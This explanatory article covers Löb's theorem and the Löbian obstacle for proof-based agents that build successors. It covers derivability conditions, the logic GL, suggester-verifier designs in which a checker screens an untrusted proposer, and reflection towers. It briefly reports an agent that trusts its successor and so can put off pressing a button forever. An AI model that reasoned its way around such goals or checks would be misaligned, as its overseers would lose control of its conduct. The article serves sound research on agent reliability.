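# Löb's theorem and self-trust in agents that act on proofs

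## How does acting on a proof differ from acting on the truth?

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Roughly, a consistent system can prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true" only for sentences that it proves anyway. Leon Henkin raised the underlying question in 1952 and Martin Löb answered it in 1955, according to the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. Outside logic, the theorem matters for one way of designing an agent, meaning here any program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A designer who wants high assurance may let the agent act only after it has found a formal proof that the action meets its goal. Such a proof-based agent runs into trouble when it considers building a successor that works the same way, because it would have to prove that the successor's proofs are reliable.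 *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when agents keep their properties over time, and notes that research on this question historically dealt with proof-based agents.

Proof and truth come apart in such an agent's decisions. Let b be some action open to it, and compare two rules:

- **Truth rule:** do b if b leads to the goal.
- **Proof rule:** do b only if the theory T proves "if b, then the goal", written T ⊢ (b → goal); otherwise accept the default outcome.

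The default outcome is whatever happens if the agent finds no proof and leaves the world undisturbed.

The rules can be illustrated with a controller that looks after a water tank and a button. Its world is fully computable, meaning that time runs in steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a program can calculate the state at each step from the state before. The tank must never overflow, and the button should be pressed eventually, with no deadline. The inlet valve starts shut. By default it stays shut and nobody presses the button, so the default outcome meets the tank goal but misses the button goal. Among other things, the controller can press the button, install a program that operates the valve, or start a machine that will press the button under some condition. The button is borrowed from Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*,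 in which the agent also has a button to press and no deadline.

### Theories, proofs and the box

A theory T is a consistent set of axioms that a computer can list and that contains basic arithmetic, together with the rules of first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "not", "if", "for every" and "there is"). The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA). Some of its axioms fix how addition and multiplication work, such as x + 0 = x. The rest are axioms of induction: if 0 has a property, and the property always passes from a number to the next one, then every number has it. ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can formalise most of their subject, is much stronger and contains PA under a suitable translation.

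A proof in T is a finite list of formulas. Each line is an axiom of T or of logic, or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, such as inferring ψ from φ and "if φ then ψ". If some proof ends in φ, then φ is provable in T, written T ⊢ φ. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a program can check one by comparing each line with the axioms and rules.

Kurt Gödel turned this checking into arithmetic by giving every formula a number. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* works through his scheme, in which the symbol 0 has the code 1 and the equals sign has the code 5. The formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1, and using these codes as exponents of the first three primes gives 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Factoring 2430 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number in the same way, with the codes of its lines as the exponents. These numbers are very large, and nobody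 computes them in practice, but the coding makes "p is the code of a proof in T of the sentence with code n" a relation between two numbers, which a computer can check and the language of arithmetic can express.

The sentence □φ (read "box φ") expresses that some number p is the code of a proof of φ in T. It is a claim about numbers in T's own language, which T may prove, refute or leave open, whereas T ⊢ φ is a statement about T made from outside T. The notation is slightly misleading, according to the textbook, because □φ contains only the code number of φ, not φ itself.

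### Truth, and two kinds of condition

A sentence of arithmetic is true if it holds of the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which logicians call the standard model. Its truth does not depend on whether any theory proves it.

The controller's goals have two logical forms. "The tank never overflows" is a universal condition, or Π1 sentence, because it is true if every moment passes a check that a computer can carry out, here comparing the water level with the rim. "The button goes down eventually" is an existential condition, or Σ1 sentence, because it is true if some moment passes such a check. Strictly, the check may contain only searches with a limit fixed beforehand. Goals about a simulated world fit this definition if they are stated in terms of records of the world's history. The button goal becomes "there is a number that codes a correct record of the world up to some step,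 ending with the button down", and the tank goal becomes "every number that codes a correct record has the level below the rim throughout". □φ is also existential, since it is true if some number codes a proof of φ.

T proves every true existential sentence. Suppose the button goes down at step 40. Then the sentence "the button goes down at some step" has a witness, the record of those 40 steps, which a finite calculation can check. T's axioms are strong enough to prove each line of that calculation, so T proves "the button goes down at step 40", and "the button goes down at some step" follows by logic. Hetzl (2026) gives this argument in *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* for a system called Q, which is little more than PA without the induction axioms, so the argument holds for every theory that contains Q's axioms.

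A true universal sentence, by contrast, may have no proof in T. A single overflow refutes "the tank never overflows", and T can verify the overflow by calculation. But checking finitely many steps without finding an overflow doesn't prove the sentence. A proof requires a general argument, such as one showing that at every step at least as much water leaves the tank as enters it.

Q, for example, proves 3 + 5 = 5 + 3 and every other numerical case of x + y = y + x, but it does not prove the law for all x and y. Hetzl demonstrates this by adding two extra objects, a and b, to the ordinary numbers and stipulating that a plus anything is a and b plus anything is b. The remaining sums and products can be defined so that all of Q's axioms still hold, but a + b is a, while b + a is b. Whatever follows from the axioms must hold in every structure that satisfies them, so Q cannot prove the general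 law. PA can, by induction. PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem, which states that certain sequences of numbers always eventually reach zero, but ZFC does. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that every theory of this kind leaves some sentence neither proved nor refuted, and either that sentence or its negation is true.

### Why no agent can follow the truth rule

No program can follow the truth rule in general, even for the tank. For any program q, one of the controller's possible actions is to start q and open the inlet permanently if q ever halts. The tank then overflows if and only if q halts. A controller that could tell, for every q, whether this action keeps the tank safe would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

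Waiting for the truth to appear on a list would not help either, because no computer can list all the truths of arithmetic. If one could, then for any q, either "q halts" or "q never halts" would eventually appear on the list, and the halting problem would again have a solution. Hetzl uses an argument of this type to prove that no such list exists. A computer can, however, list the theorems of T by going through all finite sequences of formulas and keeping those that are proofs. So whichever T one picks, its theorems and the truths of arithmetic cannot be the same set.

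Alfred Tarski's theorem, from 1933, goes further and shows that arithmetical truth is not even definable in the language of arithmetic. Suppose a formula Tr(x) held of exactly the code numbers of true sentences. By Gödel's coding, for every formula A(x) there is a sentence that is true exactly if A holds of that sentence's own code. Taking "not Tr(x)" as A(x) gives a sentence L that is true exactly if Tr does not hold of L's code, that is, exactly if L is not true. This is a contradiction, so there is no such formula Tr.

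An agent with a single goal can write "b → goal" directly, without using the word "true". The restriction matters when the agent has to reason about its proofs in general, because no single arithmetical sentence can express "every sentence that T proves is true". Arithmetic can express the single case □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ", which logicians call a reflection principle. It can also define truth for limited classes of sentences. Hetzl shows this for universal conditions alone and for existential conditions alone, though a program could not use either definition to sort the true from the false.

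### Soundness is more than consistency

A theory is sound if all its theorems are true, and consistent if it proves no contradiction. The arithmetic sentence Con(T) expresses the consistency of T. It is the negation of □⊥, where ⊥ stands for a fixed falsehood such as "0 is not equal to 0". Con(T) is a universal condition because it amounts to the claim that no number is the code of a proof of ⊥. An inconsistent theory is useless to a proof-based agent because it proves every sentence, including "b → goal" for every b.

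Soundness implies consistency, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true. The converse is false, and the standard counterexample uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. By that theorem, no consistent theory strong enough to reason about its own proofs can prove its own consistency. PA is such a theory, so it cannot prove Con(PA), the sentence stating that PA is consistent. Adding the negation of Con(PA) to PA as an axiom therefore produces no contradiction. The resulting theory, PA*, is consistent but unsound, because the new axiom is false.

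Suppose a machine examines one number per step, starting from 0, and presses the button when it reaches the code of a proof of ⊥ in PA. PA is consistent, so the machine never presses. But PA* proves, falsely, that it will, because the new axiom states that such a code exists. PA* also proves, for each particular step, that the machine does not press at that step. Gödel called this ω-inconsistency. It is not an outright contradiction, because a proof is finite and cannot combine the infinitely many denials into a single proof that the machine never presses. A designer who searched PA* for contradictions would therefore never discover that anything was wrong.

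The false theorem here is existential. It could not have been universal, like the tank's condition, because consistency alone rules out false theorems of that kind.

### An untrusted suggester and a simple checker

The proof rule also has a computational problem, because an agent cannot always tell when the "otherwise" clause applies. A search through all proofs will find a proof of b → goal if there is one, but will run forever if there is none. Hetzl shows that no program can decide in general which sentences a consistent theory of this strength proves. A working agent therefore has to stop searching at some point and take the default.

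Fallenstein and Soares's suggester-verifier architecture deals with this by dividing the agent in two. The suggester is a program that may be very clever but doesn't have to be trusted. Given an observation, it returns either an error or an action with a formal proof, in a theory such as ZFC, that the action's expected utility (its average score over the possible outcomes) is at least that of a fixed fallback action. The verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the fallback. Nobody has to calculate the expected utilities, because the proof uses only their definition.

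The agent either does the same as the fallback or does something that T proves to be at least as good. It therefore does no worse than the fallback, "as long as we believe that the theorems of T are actually true". This guarantee depends on T being sound, not on how clever or honest the suggester is. Even a hostile suggester can do no more harm through a valid proof than the theorems of T permit. Fallenstein and Soares propose starting with "do nothing" as the fallback, because it is at least unlikely to destroy the world. They note that the design closely resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code after proving that the rewrite is an improvement.

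Software engineers had separately arrived at the same division of labour. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) traces it from LCF, Robin Milner's proof system of the 1970s, to present-day proof assistants such as Lean. She suggests using it for programs that modify themselves, where large language models, among others, could propose the changes. Her main example is modifying the interpreter of a programming language, where a change must come with a proof that it extends the language without disturbing what already worked. The check accepts a rule that lets a number act as a multiplier, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 while (+ 1 2) remains 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists for it.

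That refusal was right, but a refusal can also be a mistake. Suppose the suggester offers a valve program that fills the tank to a safe level and stops, but that also checks one number per step and floods the tank if that number codes a proof of ⊥ in T. T is consistent, so the tank never overflows. To prove this, however, T would have to prove Con(T), which it cannot do by Gödel's second theorem. The checker therefore rejects a safe program, and it cannot distinguish this case from a dangerous one because it receives no valid proof in either. The harm from a wrong refusal depends on the default outcome. Here the tank stays empty but does not flood. If the proposal had concerned the button, a refusal would have meant that the button goal failed altogether.

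A provable falsehood causes the opposite problem, because it can lead the agent to accept an action that fails. Suppose the controller's theory is PA*, and the suggester proposes leaving the button to the machine that waits for a contradiction in PA. The checker accepts a valid proof that the button will be pressed, but it never is. Every part of the agent has worked as designed, and only the axioms are at fault. Fallenstein and Soares grant that formal logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code but a poor one for describing a physical environment, so in practice a false description of the world could do the same damage. The controller's world is computable, so that concern doesn't apply, but T must still be sound. The designer can justify trusting its soundness by reflecting, outside T, on what the axioms mean. An agent that can reason only in T would need to prove that soundness,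 or enough of it, in T.

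## What does Löb's theorem say, and why does it hold?

Löb's theorem began as the answer to a question that Leon Henkin posed in the problem section of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in June 1952. To prove his first incompleteness theorem, Gödel had built a sentence G that is equivalent in T to its own unprovability, so that T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. A consistent T cannot prove G. Henkin considered a sentence H that expresses its own provability, so that T ⊢ H ↔ □H, and asked whether T proves H or leaves it undecided.

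Assuming that T is sound does not settle whether it proves H. Since H is equivalent to □H, it is true if T proves it and false if T does not, and both possibilities are coherent. In *The Henkin Sentence*, Halbach and Visser (2014) suggest why Henkin did not ask whether T might refute H. Refuting H would amount to proving ¬□H, and so to proving that at least one sentence is unprovable. Since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, T would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

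Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula stands for "provable". He accepted any formula P(x) such that T proves P(n) exactly when n is the code of a theorem. Henkin gave a simple example of such a formula, "x is not q, and x is provable", where q is the code of the sentence that results from putting q for x. That sentence begins "q is not q", so T refutes it. The formula still meets Kreisel's condition, because the only number it rules out is q, which is not the code of a theorem. If the formula is instead "x is q, or x is provable", with q chosen in the same way, T proves the resulting sentence at once. In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that such formulas apply to the right numbers without expressing provability. His question remained open for the standard formula, "some number codes a proof of x".

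Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that T does prove H. An earlier version of his paper dealt with Henkin's sentence only, and the referee suggested a more general statement. The referee was Henkin, as he later confirmed to Visser. The general statement is Löb's theorem:

> If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

Henkin's sentence is a special case. T proves H ↔ □H, so it proves □H → H, and by the theorem it proves H. For other sentences the theorem is a limitation, because T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only if it can prove φ itself, even though the conditional looks much weaker than φ because it doesn't assert φ.

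### The Santa Claus argument

The proof imitates a paradox, which the chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* presents as an argument for the existence of Santa Claus. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose that S is true. Then the conditional it states holds, and since S is true, Santa Claus exists. Deriving "Santa Claus exists" from "S is true" proves the conditional, which is S itself. So S is true without the supposition, and Santa Claus exists.

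The same argument works for any other conclusion. Logicians call this Curry's paradox. Löb included a version of it at his referee's suggestion and pointed out that it does not use the word "not". Logicians can therefore use it to test the consistency of formal systems that have no symbol for negation.

Arithmetic avoids the paradox because, by Tarski's theorem, no arithmetical formula expresses truth. The paradox relies on inferring "φ is true" from φ, and φ from "φ is true". Arithmetic does have a formula for provability, but only the first inference carries over in general. If T proves φ, it can also prove that φ is provable. The second inference, from "φ is provable" to φ, is called the reflection principle, and T doesn't have it in general. Löb found that the argument needs this principle only once, for the final conclusion. So if T can prove the reflection principle for that one sentence,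 T proves the sentence.

### Three conditions on provability

The proof uses three facts about the box, known as the derivability conditions:

- **D1:** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. Whatever T proves, T also proves to be provable.
- **D2:** T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). If "φ → ψ" and φ are both provable, then so is ψ.
- **D3:** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. If φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable.

D1 holds because, when T proves φ, □φ is a true existential statement, and T proves every true statement of this kind. D2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ when ψ is added as the last line. T can express this procedure and prove that it works.

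D3 is harder to prove, because it requires carrying out the reasoning behind D1 within T for an unspecified proof. *The Unprovability of Consistency* estimates that this takes about a dozen tedious pages and refers readers to George Boolos's *The Logic of Provability* for the details. The proof shows more generally that T ⊢ σ → □σ for every existential condition σ. D3 is the case where σ is □φ, which is itself existential. Q, which has no induction axioms, is too weak to meet all three conditions. PA and its extensions meet them, and from here on T is one of these theories.

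D1 is a rule about theorems and does not mean that T proves φ → □φ for every φ. For instance, Con(T) is true but T cannot prove it, so the implication Con(T) → □Con(T) is false.

Löb started from a longer list of conditions, most of them from a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, but Halbach and Visser note that his proof needs only these three. The conditions are so weak that even the formula "x = x" satisfies them, although it does not express provability. This is not a problem, because Löb wanted a result about every formula that meets the conditions, including the standard formula for provability. Kreisel's refutable example violates D2, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem.

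### The proof, line by line

Let φ be any sentence for which T proves □φ → φ. The proof needs a counterpart of the Santa Claus sentence, a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". In symbols, T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ).

A sentence cannot contain its own code number written out in full, because the code is too large to fit. Löb used Gödel's method to avoid this problem. Let B(k, n) be the code of the formula obtained by replacing the variable a with the number n in the formula with code k. This is a calculation on codes, so arithmetic can describe it. Now let k be the code of the formula "if the sentence with code B(a, a) is provable, then φ". Replacing a with k gives the sentence "if the sentence with code B(k, k) is provable, then φ". By the definition of B, the code of this sentence is B(k, k). The sentence therefore refers to itself by describing its code, and it can serve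 as L.

T then proves each of the following lines:

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | construction of L |
| 2 | L → (□L → φ) | from 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | from 2 by D1 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → φ) | from 3 by D2 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | from 4 by D2 |
| 6 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 7 | □L → □φ | from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | the assumption about φ |
| 9 | □L → φ | from 7 and 8 |
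| 10 | L | from 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □L | from 10 by D1 |
| 12 | φ | from 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every sentence φ and correspond to the first half of the Santa Claus argument. If L is provable, then so are "if L is provable, then φ" and "L is provable", so φ is provable. Line 8 uses the assumption to get from □φ to φ, and it is the only line that needs it. The rest follows the Santa Claus argument again. Line 9 is the conditional that L is equivalent to, so T proves L, then □L, and finally φ.

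The steps in the table are the same whatever φ is about and whether or not it is true. Given a proof of □φ → φ, a program could follow the twelve lines to write out a proof of φ.

### Gödel's second theorem as a special case

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is the contradiction ⊥. The reflection principle is then □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, or Con(T), because ⊥ is false by logic alone. By Löb's theorem, if T ⊢ Con(T), then T ⊢ ⊥, so a consistent T does not prove its own consistency.

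Gödel noted this case in a 1933 paper, which Halbach and Visser quote. He remarked that provability in a fixed system containing arithmetic cannot obey the law □(□φ → φ), because applying it to 0 ≠ 0 would make the system's consistency provable in the system. Löb showed that T cannot prove the reflection principle for any sentence it does not prove, not just for contradictions.

Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, which says that T does not prove φ. T proves that this is equivalent to the consistency of T together with ¬φ, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

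A theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence in any case, since an inconsistent theory also proves that it is consistent. *The Unprovability of Consistency* says Gödel's result matters for what it implies about proving one theory's consistency in another. Hilbert had hoped to show that strong theories such as ZFC are consistent by reasoning in a much weaker one. But ZFC does not prove Con(ZFC), and ZFC proves everything PA proves, so PA does not prove Con(ZFC) either.

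### The theorem inside T, and the logic GL

Löb's theorem is a statement about T, but T can also prove a version of it in its own language:

> T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

Let M be the sentence □(□φ → φ) → □φ. To show that T proves M, it is enough, by Löb's theorem, to show that T proves □M → M. So suppose, reasoning in T, that □M and □(□φ → φ) both hold. By D3, □□(□φ → φ) also holds. Applying D2 to this and □M gives □□φ. Applying D2 again, to □(□φ → φ) and □□φ, gives □φ, which is what M requires.

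The box around (□φ → φ) is essential because the theorem requires a proof of this reflection principle, not merely its truth. People sometimes quote the theorem as (□φ → φ) → φ, but if T is sound, that formula fails for any false φ, because φ has no proof and □φ → φ is therefore true. With ⊥ for φ, the boxed version becomes □Con(T) → ¬Con(T), so T proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it is inconsistent.

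The boxed formula is the characteristic axiom of GL, a logic named after Gödel and Löb. GL's formulas contain only sentence letters, connectives such as "not" and "if", and the box. Its axioms are the laws of propositional logic, the formula in D2 and □(□A → A) → □A. Its rules are to infer B from A and A → B, and to infer □A once A is a theorem. D3 need not be an axiom, since Dick de Jongh derived it from the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the boxed formula appeared as a modal principle in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not consider arithmetic.

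In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL is complete for PA. A formula is a theorem of GL exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences and reading the box as provability in PA. A program can decide whether a formula is a theorem of GL, although no program can decide whether an arithmetical sentence is a theorem of PA. A computer can therefore answer questions about provability that can be expressed in GL's simple language.

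Adding the reflection principle, □A → A, to GL as an axiom for every A would make GL inconsistent. Taking A to be ⊥ gives □⊥ → ⊥, and the rule for the box gives □(□⊥ → ⊥). GL's own axiom then gives □⊥, which together with □⊥ → ⊥ gives ⊥.

GL also shows that self-reference can be eliminated. A sentence that refers to itself only inside a box, as G, H and L do, is provably equivalent to a sentence that doesn't refer to itself. Gödel's G is equivalent to Con(T), Henkin's H to 0 = 0, and the sentence L from the proof to □φ → φ, the reflection principle for φ. Line 7 of the table, □L → □φ, is therefore equivalent to the boxed form of Löb's theorem.

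### What T proves about its own proofs

If T is sound, all of its reflection principles are true, including those it cannot prove, so Löb's theorem does not show that T is unreliable. When φ is true, "if φ is provable, then φ" is true because its second half is. When φ is false, a sound T does not prove it, so the conditional is true because its first half is false. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* notes that PA proves none of the reflection principles for false sentences, even though they are all true of the ordinary numbers.

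T does prove some reflection principles. If T proves φ, it also proves □φ → φ, because a conditional follows from its second half. These cases are trivial, since the principle adds nothing to a theorem T already has. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates the other cases with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is false and nobody knows it. The claim that it is true if provable may still seem reasonable, but if T could prove that claim, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove the false hypothesis.

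The illustration relied on the Riemann hypothesis being open. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, announced a proof of it written for the proof assistant Lean. The proof runs to 17 million lines, and the next day independent mathematicians reported that several proof checkers had accepted it, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The Riemann hypothesis is now a trivial case for any theory that can carry out this proof.

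Con(ZFC) is a more durable example, because no one will ever find a proof of it in ZFC, provided ZFC is consistent. Its reflection principle is "if ZFC proves that ZFC is consistent, then ZFC is consistent". This sounds trivial, and it is true because ZFC has no such proof, but ZFC cannot prove it. ZFC does prove that if it proves Con(ZFC), then it is inconsistent. If ZFC also proved the reflection principle, the two conditionals would together let it prove that Con(ZFC) has no proof in ZFC. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so ZFC would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible if it is consistent.

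The problem affects plain arithmetic as much as it affects deep or self-referential sentences. For example, T refutes 2 + 2 = 5 in a few lines, so the principle "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5" is equivalent in T to "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable". That is in turn equivalent to Con(T), because a theory that proved both 2 + 2 = 5 and its negation would be inconsistent. Since T cannot prove Con(T), it cannot prove the reflection principle for 2 + 2 = 5, even though it can refute the equation itself.

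The same goes for the controller. Suppose that the button is still up at step 40. T can prove this with a calculation of the first 40 steps. Yet T does not prove "if T proves that the button is down at step 40, then it is down at step 40". Since T proves that the button is up, proving this conditional would also let T prove that no proof of "the button is down at step 40" exists, which is a claim about infinitely many possible proofs.

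Proving a reflection principle is no sign that a theory is reliable either. The unsound theory PA* adds to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. PA* proves this axiom, so it also proves the reflection principle for it. That principle is false, because the axiom is provable in PA* but untrue. PA* also refutes the reflection principle □⊥ → ⊥, where □ now stands for provability in PA*, even though this principle is true because PA* is consistent. PA* proves that PA is inconsistent, and any proof of ⊥ in PA would also be a proof in PA*, so PA* proves □⊥ and therefore refutes □⊥ → ⊥.

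T lacks a general statement about proofs, but it proves each particular instance of that statement. For any sentence φ and any particular number p, T proves "if p codes a proof of φ, then φ". If p does code a proof of φ, T proves φ by the steps of that proof. If it doesn't, T proves this by calculation, and the conditional holds because its first half is false. When φ is 2 + 2 = 5 and T is consistent, the second case applies to every p, so T proves separately for 0, 1, 2 and each later number that it does not code a proof of φ.

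The principle □φ → φ, by contrast, amounts to "for every p, if p codes a proof of φ, then φ". T may prove this for each particular number p without proving the general statement, just as Q proves every numerical instance of x + y = y + x but not the general law. Löb's theorem shows that T proves the general statement only if T proves φ.

A controller that has a proof of "b → goal" therefore doesn't need to prove that its proofs are reliable, because the proof already ends in that statement. It would need the reflection principle only to draw conclusions from proofs it hasn't seen, such as those a successor might find later.

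## Why can a proof-based agent not approve a successor that reasons as it does?

A proof-based agent may have reasons to build a successor, such as moving to a faster computer or repairing a flaw in its own code. Building one is an action, so the agent, called the parent, needs a proof that this action meets the goal. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) worked out what such a proof must contain and found that the parent cannot complete it if the successor uses the same theory. They named this failure the Löbian obstacle.

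### Two registers

Consider a parent agent that controls two registers, memory cells that each hold a number. The agent earns $20 if the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, earns nothing if the registers are left untouched, and loses $1,000 if they hold anything else. The parent may write the numbers itself or build a successor to do it. Suppose the successor writes x and y only after finding a proof in T that x + y = 8 and x × y = 12, and otherwise leaves the registers alone. Let Good(x, y) stand for these two equations.

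A designer can see that this successor is harmless. T is sound and the successor writes only pairs that T proves good, so the worst possible result is $0. The parent has to give the same argument inside T:

1. If the successor writes x and y, then □Good(x, y).
2. If □Good(x, y), then Good(x, y).
3. Therefore, if the successor writes x and y, then Good(x, y).

The parent can prove line 1 by reading the successor's code, which writes only after a proof has passed the checker. Line 2 is the reflection principle for Good(x, y). By Löb's theorem, T proves it for a particular pair only if T proves that the pair is good, which it does only for 2 and 6, in either order. T refutes Good(1, 1) in a few lines, so the reflection principle for that pair is equivalent to Con(T), as it was for 2 + 2 = 5. The parent knows that writing 1 and 1 would lose $1,000, but it can't prove that the successor will never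 find a proof of Good(1, 1).

A cleverer argument for line 3 would not help if the successor takes its proofs from an untrusted suggester and the parent wants a guarantee that holds whatever the suggester offers. Suppose T proved such a guarantee. T also proves that if T were inconsistent, a proof of Good(1, 1) would exist, and that a successor given this proof would write 1 and 1. The guarantee rules that out, so T would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says is impossible if T is consistent.

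The parent therefore refuses to build the successor, however unlikely it is that T is inconsistent, because the proof rule makes no exception for small risks. With these payoffs, an agent that maximised expected money would build the successor if the chance of a bad pair were below 1 in 51 and the only alternative were to leave the registers alone.

The difficulty comes from the successor's use of proofs, not from the arithmetic. If the successor instead added and multiplied the two numbers and wrote them only when the results were 8 and 12, line 3 could be proved in T by tracing this calculation for arbitrary x and y, and the parent would approve. But this works only because a short calculation is enough to check whether a pair is good. No finite calculation shows that a tank never overflows, so a successor in charge of the tank needs a more general form of reasoning.

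### The same gap with expected utilities

Fallenstein and Soares derive the obstacle for their suggester-verifier agent, which takes an action only with a proof that its expected utility is at least that of the fallback. Suppose the agent considers an action a that leaves it with a new policy π′, a rule for choosing its next action from its next observation o′. The expected utility of a is then

> EU(a) = P(∗) × EU(∗) + Σ P(o′) × EU′(o′, π′(o′)).

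The sum runs over all possible next observations, and P(o′) is the probability of each. EU′(o′, π′(o′)) is the expected utility if the new policy then acts on o′. The symbol ∗ covers cases where the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so the agent's next step is no longer to receive an observation and choose an action.

Let f be the old fallback and f′ the new one. Fallenstein and Soares assume that T proves the equation above, and also proves that an agent which took a and then simply followed f′ would do at least as well as f. What remains is to prove that the new policy does at least as well as its own fallback:

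> For every o′, EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)).

Every term in the sum is then at least as large as under f′, so EU(a) ≥ EU(f) and the agent may take the action.

If the new policy is again a suggester-verifier, the parent can tell from its code that the successor either falls back on f′, which makes the two sides equal, or takes an action for which its checker has accepted a proof of the inequality. In the second case, the parent must infer the inequality from the fact that T proves it. If T could prove that this inference holds for every observation and every action, then by Löb's theorem T would prove the inequality for all of them. That would make f′ the worst possible policy. For example, if f′ were "do nothing", T would prove that flooding the tank is at least as good as doing nothing.

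An agent's inability to approve a successor that reasons as it does is sometimes useful. Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent allowed to trust such a successor can put off pressing a button forever, while one that uses plain ZFC cannot justify the delay and presses it.

### Successors with weaker theories

Löb's theorem concerns a theory's reflection principles for its own proofs. If the successor uses a different theory T′, the parent only needs to prove "if T′ proves φ, then φ", which may well be possible in T. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) defines one proof system as trusting another about a statement if the first proves that the statement is true whenever the second proves it. ZFC trusts PA in this sense because it can construct the natural numbers as sets, prove that they satisfy PA's axioms, and prove that the rules of logic preserve truth. A parent that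 uses ZFC can therefore approve a successor that uses PA.

Let T+1 be T with a reflection principle added as an axiom for each formula φ(n): "for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)". Let T+2 add the same principles for T+1, and so on. If T is sound, its reflection principles are true, so T+1 is also sound, and so is every later theory in the sequence. Each theory proves the reflection principles for the theories before it, but not all of its own.

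Fallenstein and Soares start the tower with T₀ = ZFC. In their example, an agent that uses T₇ approves a successor that uses T₆, which can then approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀, where this argument justifies no further rewrite. All the theories are consistent if we assume ZFC and the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal (an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove there is one). Fallenstein and Soares do not find the solution "particularly satisfactory".

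An agent could also start at an infinite level of the tower. The ordinals continue past the counting numbers 0, 1, 2, ... with ω, ω+1, ω+2 and so on, and T+ω contains the axioms of every T+n with n finite. A parent at T+ω can approve a successor at any finite level, such as T+1,000,000, but this choice fixes how many rewrites remain. The parent cannot leave the choice of level to the successor, because it would then have to trust all the finite levels at once. Any proof in T+ω uses only finitely many axioms and is therefore already a proof in some T+n, so trusting every finite level would amount to trusting T+ω, the parent's own system. A parent at T+(ω+1) can trust T+ω, but it cannot trust its own system either. Since every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite, an agent that moves down the tower at each rewrite must stop after finitely many rewrites, wherever it starts.

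Amin structures her self-modifying interpreters similarly. Each level has a gate that accepts or rejects changes, and a gate's criteria can change only through the gate one level up. She lists the proof theory of such iterated reflection as an open question.

An agent that moves down also loses some of its ability to solve problems. Goodstein's theorem, which PA cannot prove, is an example. To form a Goodstein sequence, we write a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. We replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1 to get the next term. We then write that term in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and continue. Starting from 3 gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4 gives 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109, and the terms keep growing for a very long time, but this sequence also reaches 0, after more than 10^100,000,000 steps.

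For each particular starting number, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0. PA also proves that it has such a proof for every starting number. But it cannot infer from this that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. PA+1 can, because its additional axioms allow that inference. Adding only Con(PA) to PA would not be enough.

Suppose someone offers the controller a machine that reads a number from a dial and presses the button once the Goodstein sequence from that number reaches 0. A parent that uses PA+1 can prove that the machine will press the button whatever number the dial shows, so it may start the machine at once. Its successor, which uses PA, can't prove this and would have to refuse unless it first learned the number. The parent would have approved a successor less capable than itself, although the usual purpose of self-modification is to become more capable.

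### Three requirements

The obstacle arises only when a self-modifying agent must meet all three of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirements, so dropping any one of them removes it.

Under the Vingean principle, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, a parent should not have to predict exactly what its successor will do. *Vingean reflection* illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible games and had good reason to believe it was playing to win. In the formal setting, the parent refers to the successor's actions only in general terms, as in "every action the successor takes meets the goal".

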